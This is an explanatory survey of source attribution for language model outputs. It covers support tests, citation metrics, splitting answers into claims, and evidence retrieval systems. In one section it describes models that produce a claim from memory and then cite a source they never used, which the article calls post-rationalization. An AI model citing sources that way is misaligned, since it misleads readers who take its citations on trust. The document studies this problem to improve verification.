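# Grounding model statements in sources: checking claims against retrieved passages, revising them and citing them

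## What it means to attribute a statement to a source

In research on language models, attribution means linking a statement in a model's answer to a passage of text that supports it. The statement, called a claim, can be a whole sentence or part of one, as long as a reader could check it against a source. The passage may come from a web page, a product manual or a court ruling. It supports the claim if a reader would agree that the claim is true according to the passage. The most familiar products of this work are search assistants that put links after their sentences. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of the field, identifies 134 relevant papers, including 96 from 2024 and 28 from 2023.

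### Why a fluent answer may contain unsupported statements

A language model writes by choosing likely next words, based on patterns it learned in training. When a sentence about an album needs a release date, the model will usually supply one, even if the right date was uncommon in its training data. Some of the resulting errors may be unavoidable. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) recounts that in 2024, Kalai and Vempala derived a lower bound on how often a calibrated model (one whose probabilities match how often it is right) must hallucinate on certain classes of facts. Most benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". As a result, developers end up training and selecting models that guess.

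The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant documents and places them in the model's input before it writes. This lowers the error rate but does not eliminate errors. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists several reasons: the passages may be on topic but lack the needed fact, documents may contradict each other, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input.

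Models can add unsupported claims even when they have the right document and are told to use nothing else. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave models documents of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) and asked for long answers based only on those documents. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed on 74.2% of the requests. A response failed if it contained a single ungrounded claim or was too vague to be useful, so the failure rate is not the share of sentences that lacked support. The graders were also language models, and they matched human ratings only about three times in four. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

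Even if a reader confirms that a cited source is real and relevant, it may not support the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but SimpleQA's creators required answers that do not change over time.

Unsupported statements are not always false, which makes them harder to notice. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, loaded the same 1,000 documents into three commercial question-answering products. They found 18 questions that the documents could not answer and put each one to every product three times. Google's product answered in 53 of its 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct. The model had evidently drawn on its training, and an ordinary accuracy score would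 have counted all 33 as successes. The sample is small, and the researchers work for the company whose product did best on this measure, but the correct answers still show that an answer can be accurate without being supported by the documents.

### The AIS test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard test of whether a source supports a statement, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The system supplies a statement *s* together with parts *P* of a source. The statement passes if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

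Most sentences depend on the text around them, so they need some preparation before they can be checked against a source. In the paper's running example, a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot answers that he was 25. The full meaning of this reply, which linguists call its explicature, is that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. "George Harrison was 25 years old" would not be enough, because it leaves out when. Rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone is called decontextualization. If nobody can recover a sentence's meaning, it fails the test without being compared with the source.

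The source here is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, but not his age when the album came out. The statement still passes, because a hearer who does the subtraction would agree that it is true according to the paragraph. Support in this sense includes what follows from a passage as well as what it states.

How much inference to allow is a matter of judgment. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a model writes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues count such cases as hard. They had five annotators judge every item. The annotators first read the model's output without the source and decided whether they understood it, since people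 who can see the source tend to fill gaps in the output without noticing. They then read the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output, which failed if even one detail was unsupported.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the source's accuracy from the AIS test. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures, so a statement can pass the test and still be false.

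### Truth, support and use

Another property that the AIS test leaves out is whether the model relied on the passage at all. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the cited document was among those the model retrieved, it supports the statement, and it causally influenced the model in writing the statement. Faithfulness so defined already includes support, so the part that can vary independently is the causal influence, or use. (Some other papers say "faithfulness" when they mean support alone.)

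The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. Suppose a model states the year the bridge opened and cites one retrieved page. The pages in these four cases are invented.

| What happens | Is the claim true? | Does the page support it? | Did the model use the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A history page gives 1932. The model takes the year from it. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A guidebook has the misprint 1923. The model copies it. | No | Yes | Yes |
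| A page gives only "the early 1930s". The model reads this and writes 1932. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model produces 1932 from its training and then cites the history page. | Yes | Yes | No |

A citation is faithful when the model took the year from the cited source, whether that is the history page or the misprinted guidebook. If the model wrote 1932 from its training and added the history page afterwards, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Readers can't detect this from the answer alone because, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out, the same text can come from a document or from memory.

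If the cited page supports a claim, it matters little whether the model used the page to a reader who opens it and finds the year there, because the evidence is the same either way. It matters more to a reader who takes the citation on trust, because a model writing from memory might have written 1932 whatever the page contained. Wallat and colleagues are most worried about law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that even a diligent reader may struggle to check them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) estimate that between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims came from memory in the six open models they tested, and automatic checks of support could not tell these claims from the rest.

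### From a draft to a cited or corrected answer

An attribution system can start from a finished answer, split it into claims, retrieve passages for each claim, judge whether the passages support it, and then either cite a passage or revise the claim. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) gives an example in which a model summarised a news story and wrote that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The story mentioned the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date.

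A simple rule-based program split the summary into claims but kept the arrest and the prison term in a single claim. The system then scored parts of the story by the words they shared with the claim, giving rare words more weight, and looked for the best match. It already had the source, whereas a system that works from the open web has to run a search at this step. Next, a support checker, here a language model prompted to answer yes or no, compared the claim with the source. The system turned the probabilities of the two answers into a score between 0 and 1 and sent any claim below 0.50 for repair. This claim scored 0.00, though half of it was correct.

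If the claim had passed, a citing system could have attached the matching sentence to it. Since it failed, the researchers tried three repairs. Deletion removed the whole claim, including the supported part about the prison term. Substitution replaced the claim with the story's own sentence. Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison", which keeps the supported part and drops the date. Across 916 answers, deletion left the fewest with unsupported content, as judged by three language models, but it kept only 64.3% of the original text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting.

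In post-hoc attribution, the search for evidence starts only after the text exists. This is convenient because it works on text from any model. RARR, a research-and-revise system from 2022, works this way. With inline citation, the model has the retrieved passages in its input and writes the citations as it writes the answer. A passage that the system finds after a sentence is written cannot have shaped that sentence, so Wallat and colleagues regard post-hoc citations as unfaithful by design. Inline citations can be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

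Evidence is mixed on whether statements are better supported when a system cites sources as it writes (inline) or afterwards (post-hoc). Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested both with ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. When ChatGPT was given five passages and cited them inline, the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of its sentences on average. When it answered without documents and the system then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence, the figure was 26.7%, although the answers were nearly as accurate. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found the opposite in a broader comparison of eight methods. Their human evaluators judged every claim properly backed in 78% of post-hoc answers and 69% of inline ones. The two results are probably compatible, because the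 post-hoc method of Gao and colleagues attached a passage without checking it, whereas some of those that Saxena and colleagues tested search repeatedly and verify what they find. Saxena and colleagues also found that, for both inline and post-hoc citation, adding retrieval improved citations more than any other change.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well an answer's citations support it. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their cited passages, taken together. Every statement about the outside world counts, even an obvious one, but a remark such as "Would you like to learn more?" does not. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they are attached to. A system needs both, because an answer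 that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but precision close to zero, and would be useless to the reader.

Liu and colleagues count a citation that supports only part of a statement toward precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Precision is then (*F* + *H*) / *N*, where *F* is the number of citations that give full support, *H* is the number of partial ones that count under this rule, and *N* is the number of all citations.

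Here is an invented answer about a lighthouse, with three sentences and four citations, A to D.

| Sentence | What the cited passages contain | Full support? |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1887 and lost its last keeper in 1974. | A: the opening in 1887. B: the last keeper's departure in 1974. | Yes, from A and B together |
| Its beam reaches 19 nautical miles. | C: the beam's range, 19 nautical miles. | Yes |
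| Ships have struck it twice. | D: one collision. | No |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. C gives full support by itself (*F* = 1), and A and B count as partial citations because together they give full support (*H* = 2). D does not count because its sentence remains unsupported. Citation precision is therefore 3/4, or 75%. Both scores would be the same even if passage C were wrong about the beam, or if the model had never used it.

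Gao and colleagues automated both measures with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. A model trained on this task takes the cited passages as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and the sentence counts as supported if the model predicts entailment. Their definition of precision differs a little from Liu and colleagues'. It rejects a citation that cannot support the sentence alone if the other citations support the sentence without it. In the lighthouse example, precision is again 75%. If the first sentence also cited a passage E that repeats the opening date, Liu and colleagues would count E, and precision would rise to 4/5. Under the automatic rule, A and E would both fail because each makes the other unnecessary, and precision would drop to 2/5. Other papers use the same names for different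 quantities. In Saxena and colleagues, citation recall is the share of a dataset's reference citations that the system finds. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

The numbers also depend on claim granularity, which is how finely a system splits an answer before checking it. If the first sentence about the lighthouse is split into two claims, one about the opening and one about the keeper, three of four claims have support and recall rises from 67% to 75%, even though the answer is the same.

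Passage granularity is how finely a system divides its sources into units it can cite. Gao and colleagues used 100-word passages, partly because people can check them more easily, while Bing Chat at the time cited whole web pages. Most research has used large units. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of the studies cited whole documents, 40% paragraphs and 12% single sentences.

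## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

In the news summary about an arrest, a rule-based program left two statements in one claim, so the whole claim failed even though half of it was correct. Most newer systems use a language model instead. The model leaves out anything that can't be checked, decides what unclear sentences mean, splits each sentence into sub-claims and rewrites each sub-claim so that it makes sense on its own.

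### Four steps from a sentence to its claims

Suppose a user asks who the astronomer Marta Lind was, and a model answers: "Marta Lind ran a small observatory with her sister Ida. In a remarkable feat, she discovered a comet on 4 May 1931 and published its orbit the following year." (The sisters and the comet are fictional.) The second sentence changes as follows.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Select what is checkable | She discovered a comet on 4 May 1931 and published its orbit the following year. |
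| Resolve ambiguity | Marta Lind discovered a comet on 4 May 1931 and published its orbit the following year. |
| Decompose | (a) Marta Lind discovered a comet on 4 May 1931. (b) Marta Lind published its orbit the following year. |
| Decontextualize | (a) The astronomer Marta Lind discovered a comet on 4 May 1931. (b) In 1932, the astronomer Marta Lind published the orbit of the comet she had discovered in 1931. |

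Selection removes "in a remarkable feat" because it is an opinion. Claimify, a Microsoft Research splitter described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), also removes speculation, advice and statements too general to check. If a sentence mixes checkable and uncheckable content, Claimify keeps the checkable part. One answer included the statement that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, and Claimify dropped "mind blowing" but kept the figure.

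How much of an answer is left to check depends on the text and on what the annotators count as a factual claim. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test set of answers from Microsoft Copilot, 63% of sentences contained a factual claim. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, counted as factual 85% of 2,907 sentences from a set of long Chinese answers. Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators disagreed often at first. Their agreement score was only 0.44 in the first practice round, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and it was 0.72 after two rounds of practice and discussion.

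The next step is to work out who "she" is, since grammatically it could be either sister. The question was about Marta, so most readers would take "she" to mean her, and the system can put in her name. If the user had asked about both sisters, it would be unclear from the text who found the comet.

Decomposition then gives two sub-claims, but the second can't be understood on its own, because "its orbit" and "the following year" referred to the first half of the sentence. Decontextualization restores the missing information, but claim (b) then also contains the year of the discovery. If a source dates the discovery to 1930, both claims fail, although the model made only one mistake.

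Systems arrange these steps differently. SAFE, a fact-checking system from 2024, splits a sentence with one prompt and decontextualizes the pieces with another, while Claimify does both with one prompt. Systems also differ in how much surrounding text they give the model. Too little context can make even selection impossible. For example, the bullet point "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be a recommendation or a report of what some company does, and the model can't determine which without the line that introduces the list.

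### Atomic facts

The practice of checking answers in very small pieces spread after *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used it to score biographies written by language models. The paper defines an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A test like AIS fails a statement for one unsupported detail, so it gives a mixed sentence the same result as one that is wrong throughout.

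Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the results. Other annotators compared each fact with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. An answer's FActScore is the share of all its facts that are supported, and a model's score is the average over its answers, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. This annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated the scores with an error below 2%. These models are long out of date, but many later systems still follow the method.

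The score depends on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states the same three. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia partly because they fit these assumptions fairly well.

Min and colleagues also looked at 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and categorized seven as errors that could be found only by reading a whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. This is unsupported because Wikipedia doesn't mention it, but he may still have done so.

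### Why "atomic" has no settled meaning

The phrase "one piece of information" doesn't specify how finely to split an answer. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compares several splitting methods on the same 6,000 biographies. Three prompts from earlier work produced averages of 20.2, 32.6 and 32.9 sub-claims per biography. The paper's own method produced an average of 43.5, more than twice the lowest of those averages.

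Their method borrows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea of an atomic fact, which is a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. They split 21 example sentences by hand this way and put a selection of them into the prompt. The examples seem to matter more than the instruction. The prompts that gave 32.6 and 32.9 sub-claims had differently worded instructions but the same examples, and they produced identical lists for a test sentence about the mathematician John Nash.

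Even the Russellian method stopped well short of the smallest possible claims. Given a sentence saying that Alfred Hitchcock died on April 29, 1980, in Bel-Air, California, no method separated the day from the year or the city from the state, or produced the claim that Hitchcock had died. It is hard to say whether they should have. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into one claim for each state, but atomicity also allows further splitting into "California has implemented a ban" and finally "California exists". They see no clear endpoint and leave atomicity out of their evaluation.

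Zhang and colleagues proposed that an atomic claim should be impossible to divide without losing meaning, contain enough information to rule out ambiguity, be worth checking, and make sense without its context. They acknowledge that the definition has long been contentious. Their annotators found about two claims per factual sentence, less than half as many as Min and colleagues counted in biographies written by ChatGPT. Some of that gap must come from the difference in language and subject, but the definitions differ too, since only Zhang and colleagues require an atomic claim to make sense by itself.

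The choice of method changes the score that the same text receives, though not in a simple way. Averaged over the twelve models that wrote the biographies, the coarsest and the finest method both gave a FActScore of 33.0%. For single models they disagreed. Going from the coarsest to the finest method lowered GPT-4's score from 54.8% to 51.1% and raised that of Alpaca 13B, a small open model, from 35.1% to 38.9%. A method based on grammatical analysis gave a much lower average, 24.1%, largely because it produced odd sub-claims. From a mention of civil rights, for example, it derived "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to state. Anyone reading only the score would have blamed the models that wrote the biographies. (Whether finer splitting leads to better verdicts is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed.)

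### How much context a claim should carry

The smaller a claim is, the more easily it can become unclear whom or what it is about, and replacing "she" with a name does not always fix this. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses the example of a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The model had been writing about a Swedish footballer of that name, but if the claim omits this information, a page about another Ann Jansson can appear to confirm it.

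Gunjal and Durrett propose two criteria for a good claim, and call one that meets both a molecular fact.

- **Decontextuality:** read alone, the claim must mean what it meant in the answer, so it has to identify its people, places and events uniquely.
- **Minimality:** among the rewrites that achieve this, the best is the one that the largest number of possible evidence documents would fully support. In their notation, if *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that support a rewrite *m*, the system should choose the *m* for which *E*(*m*) is largest.

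These conflict because each identifying detail is also something the evidence has to confirm. A version that gives Jansson's nationality, sport, date of birth and club leaves no doubt about who she is. But few pages that mention her medal would also give her birthday and club, so a good source might fail to support the claim. "The Swedish footballer" is probably enough. It is easy to add too much detail. In an example from *DnDScore* (2024), another paper on combining the two steps, the source sentence is about an actor who gained recognition through *Schindler's List*, and the rewritten claims begin "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland". A film history that confirms the role but not where Neeson comes from would not fully support them.

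Gunjal and Durrett first measured how often decontextualizing a claim adds so much detail that a source supporting its central fact no longer supports the whole claim. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers, decontextualized them, and had a model write articles that supported the central fact but left out an added detail. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" had become a claim about a "compilation album", so an article that gave the year but did not call the album a compilation failed to support it. After a manual check, they concluded that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewrites had this problem, depending on the prompt. One biography contains dozens of claims, so even a low rate can affect several of them. Many added details were necessary, however, such as "in the US" in the claim "All taxes must be paid by April 15".

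Their own method is meant to add only what is needed. A first prompt has a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) identify the claim's main subject and check, from the model's own knowledge, whether several people or things share that name. If they do, the model picks a kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. A second prompt adds that detail to the claim, using the rest of the answer.

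To test it, Gunjal and Durrett used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. An automatic checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, was based on the right person's page.

| Form of the claim | Correct, all claims | Correct, supported claims | Correct, unsupported claims |
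|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact, unchanged | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Simple decontextualization | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| SAFE's decontextualization | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

Adding context helped in every form, though a simple prompt to make the claim stand alone had slightly higher overall accuracy than molecular facts. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, which a page about someone else with the same name can appear to confirm, but the checker still accepted about six in ten of these claims. In a manual check of 25 claims, 52% of the molecular versions were clear and had no unnecessary detail, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for the simple prompt. SAFE never added too much detail but left 76% of its claims ambiguous, while 24% of the molecular versions and 56% of the simple ones had more detail than they needed. With so few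 claims, these percentages are rough.

The method also relies on the information the model has about people with the same name. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this can introduce errors into a claim, because the added detail may come from the model's memory and not from the answer.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to avoid the trade-off by changing the form of a claim. It stores the core of a statement as a triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches the context as separate qualifiers. The paper's example is the claim that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. The core is (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. The triple alone would be hard to judge without the year and territory. The full sentence includes both, but it would count as entirely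 wrong if only the year were wrong.

TriQua gives the checker the core and its qualifiers together, and the checker marks the parts that are wrong. The score counts each part separately, so if only the year were wrong, two of the three units in the French example would still be supported. When the same qualifier appears in several facts, TriQua counts it once.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared TriQua with two other splitters, VeriScore and RefChecker, on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from FActScore. VeriScore writes claims as full sentences with their context, and RefChecker writes them as plain triples. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B as the underlying model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore. TriQua also had the smallest error with each of four other models, although the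 gaps were mostly small. The benefit seems to come from partial credit, because the error rose to 0.092 when the researchers scored each fact and its qualifiers as one unit. The comparison may favour TriQua somewhat, since the human scores also come from counting small facts.

On a set of longer and more abstract answers, a language model classified 95.4% of TriQua's claims as self-contained, compared with 98.0% of VeriScore's. However, VeriScore sometimes added context that was not in the answer.

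### Declining to split an ambiguous sentence

Unlike all of these methods, Claimify does not assume that the system can recover the original sentence's meaning. Before splitting a sentence, it uses a language model to judge whether the sentence has more than one plausible reading and, if so, whether the question and surrounding text settle which one is right. They settle it if a group of readers would probably agree on the reading. Otherwise, Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence.

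The system looks for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows several readings. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that AI has advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces water use on farms, most readers will choose the second reading and the system can continue. If the context instead describes both companies as "environmental pioneers", the sentence remains ambiguous.

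Another common case is a sentence whose ending may be the writer's own comment. In one example, John emphasizes how much executives have supported him over the years, and the sentence ends with "highlighting the importance of mentorship". Either John spoke about mentorship or the writer drew this lesson from his words. If the lesson is the writer's but the splitter attributes it to John, a search for evidence that he said it would fail because of the splitter's error rather than a fault in the answer.

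When the context makes clear how to read a sentence, Claimify puts what it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reader or a later program can then distinguish the added words from the original ones.

When Claimify labels a sentence ambiguous, it extracts no claims from it, even if part of the sentence is clear. One sentence in the test set described recyclable plastic bags that the company Cadel Deinking had developed and that Adidas and others had tested. Claimify could not determine whether Adidas had tested these bags or similar ones, so it also extracted no claim about who developed them, although that part was clear. The sentence stays in the answer, and a system that shows its results to readers would have to mark it as unchecked. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how often Claimify is correct when it labels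 a sentence ambiguous.

### The errors a splitter makes

A splitter can change what a sentence means, leave out part of it, or lose the context that a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson measured all three on 396 Copilot answers, using GPT-4o to run four splitters and to grade most of the results.

| Splitter | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable content kept | Uncheckable content left out | Context adequate |
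|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnDScore | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Entailment, the measure in the third column, is meant to catch changes in meaning. It requires the extracted claim to be true whenever the answer is true. About one in nine of DnDScore's claims failed this test. Wanner and colleagues recommend a simple safeguard, which is to compare each sub-claim with its original sentence and discard it if the sentence does not support it. In 80 of 84 combinations of model and splitting method, this raised the FActScore or left it unchanged, which suggests that splitters' mistakes had been lowering the models' scores.

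Coverage concerns what a splitter leaves out. The older measure checks only whether the splitter identified a sentence as containing a fact. A splitter could reduce "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" to the claims that the flag is iconic and has numerous stars and stripes, and it would get full marks despite losing both numbers and keeping an opinion. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore divide each sentence into elements, label each as checkable or not, and see which ones reappear in the claims. By this measure, VeriScore lost 44% of the checkable content, while SAFE and DnDScore kept most of it but also turned opinions and advice into claims. Claimify had the best balance but still lost about an eighth of the checkable content. Omissions are easy to overlook because a support checker receives only the extracted claims. Omitting an unsupported statement can even improve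 an answer's score.

Lost context is harder to judge by eye. "John Smith supports government regulations" can be misleading even though it looks complete. If he said it in a podcast about electric cars, a search may turn up his opposition to regulating health care and make the claim seem false. A claim that "the court" helped Bush become president by stopping the recount in Florida can refer to only one court, although it looks incomplete without the name. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore have a model write a version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for both versions, and check whether the missing context would have changed the verdict or the evidence behind it.

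Sometimes an extracted claim gets the same verdict as the original sentence, but from the wrong evidence. From a sentence describing Stephen Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies, a splitter might extract "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a John Miller who designs buildings would support that claim, and a system that cites its evidence would send the reader to that page.

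By this test, roughly a fifth of the claims from every splitter lacked adequate context. Claimify led by only about two points with Google Search, and with Bing its lead over VeriScore was too small to rule out chance. The results come from one set of answers and one model. That model also did most of the grading, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

Newer models appear to make fewer serious mistakes. In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) checked the splitting step of a system for veterinary questions, where dropping a condition from a claim could affect treatment. They examined 120 randomly chosen segments, mostly about a sentence long, that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had split into claims. Eleven of the splits had problems: five slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a reference such as "the same cohort" unresolved, and one produced claims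 with no useful content. They found no omissions and no invented facts.

The changes in meaning show that extracted claims can look correct but misstate the original text. According to one segment, advanced age combined with a structural brain lesion means a higher risk of early death. The model split this into separate claims that each factor raises the risk by itself, which was not in the original. According to another segment, the evidence for low-dose ketamine in horses with abdominal pain is limited, but the model extracted the claim that vets use ketamine for this purpose.

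To measure the effect of the faulty splits, Kartáč and colleagues corrected all eleven and reran the rest of the system. The system's score runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike FActScore, gives more weight to claims that could do harm if wrong. An unsupported drug dose lowers it far more than an unsupported remark about the size of a study. The corrections changed the scores of the eleven segments by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments. An average error that small hardly matters for comparing whole systems, but splitting errors might matter to a vet reading a single passage, because three of the eleven scores moved by more than 0.1. One fell from 1.000 to 0.733, so the faulty split had produced a perfect score for a passage that its sources only partly supported.

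## Finding evidence for each claim

After splitting an answer into claims, an attribution system has to find passages that might support them, and every later step depends on what it finds. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared systems on four collections of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced the passages the systems had retrieved with ones that human annotators had marked as relevant.

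### Turning a claim into a query

The simplest query is the claim itself. For the fictional astronomer in the previous section, this would be "The astronomer Marta Lind discovered a comet on 4 May 1931". If the date is wrong, the search may favour pages that repeat the error. A neutral question, such as "When did the astronomer Marta Lind discover a comet?", omits the date, so pages match equally well whichever date they give.

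Because one question covers only part of a claim, FacTool and Factcheck-GPT, two early fact-checking systems, have a language model write several questions about each claim and use them all as search queries. RARR also searches with questions. The human annotators who built *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set for such systems, could search with questions, names or anything else, and recorded which queries found the best evidence.

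Queries written all at once can't use each other's results. If the first search shows that Lind published under her married name, a second search can use that name only if the system writes the query after reading the first results. With the query prompt in *FactBench* (2024), the model receives its earlier queries and their results in each round and has to look for information that is still missing.

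### SAFE and the systems that followed

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, turned this kind of repeated search into a fixed procedure. It has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts and decontextualizes them.
2. The model drops any fact that is irrelevant to the user's question.
3. For each remaining fact, the model writes a Google query, and the system collects the snippets (short extracts) from the top three results.
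4. The model reads the snippets found so far and writes another query, until it has made five searches.
5. The model compares the fact with all the snippets and decides whether they support it.

This is slow, and the extra searches often find nothing new. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE took 28.7 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when it ran one step at a time. In one case, SAFE checked the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning the same snippet, in which the film's total of 50 nominations for all awards appeared just before the words "Academy Awards". SAFE misread this as 50 Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim.

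Snippets can also leave out the evidence. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, because the snippets described him only in general terms. His Wikipedia page discusses his stage work over several paragraphs. Some newer systems, including the fact-checker in *DailyReport* (2026), both search for web pages and open them.

Zhao and colleagues built a cheaper system, BAFE, which first compares each fact with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the fact, BAFE sends a single Google query and reads the titles and snippets of the top five results. On 786 facts from biographies, BAFE agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE, and took a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove that one query is better than five, because BAFE also differs from SAFE in several other ways and Wikipedia is an unusually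 good source for biographies.

In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the model at each step either gives a verdict or, if it is not confident enough, writes another search query. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE checked 559 claims for $0.20 in search fees and was about as accurate as SAFE, which cost $2.93. Requiring at least one or two searches did not improve FIRE's verdicts. With GPT-4o, a version that never searched did as well as the full system on two of three test sets.

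These savings matter less for attribution, because a model that accepts a claim without searching has no passage to cite.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of searches further by handling related claims together. It trains a small model to group claims about the same person or thing and to run a search for the whole group if it is unsure about any of them. Like FIRE, the model judges some claims without searching. After a search, it writes a short summary of the results, which it can reuse when checking later claims. Across two test sets, SAFE made an average of 107 searches per answer, FIRE 38 and EAVer 3. EAVer marked 36% to 42% of unsupported claims as supported, compared with 64% to 66% for SAFE.

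Even an unchanged system may give a different verdict on another day, because, as *PASS-FC* (2025) notes, Google's results change over time.

### How documents are cut and indexed

A system that searches its own documents first cuts them into pieces, often called chunks, and builds an index of them. The system that checked the arrest story used keyword search, in which methods such as TF-IDF and BM25 score each chunk by the words it shares with the query. In dense retrieval, an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The system converts the query in the same way and returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's.

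Neither dense retrieval nor TF-IDF is always better. In Usmanova and colleagues' tests on scientific claims, the best system using dense retrieval found 73% of the relevant documents in its top five results, compared with 22% for TF-IDF. TF-IDF outperformed dense retrieval on claims from the open web, though no method did well.

The size of the pieces matters because one vector represents the whole piece. In a long piece, the sentence with the needed fact may have little influence on the vector. A short piece may not have enough context to show what it is about. Most systems cut documents after a fixed number of tokens or at the end of a sentence or paragraph. Methods that use more compute have a language model summarise each document or describe the context of each piece.

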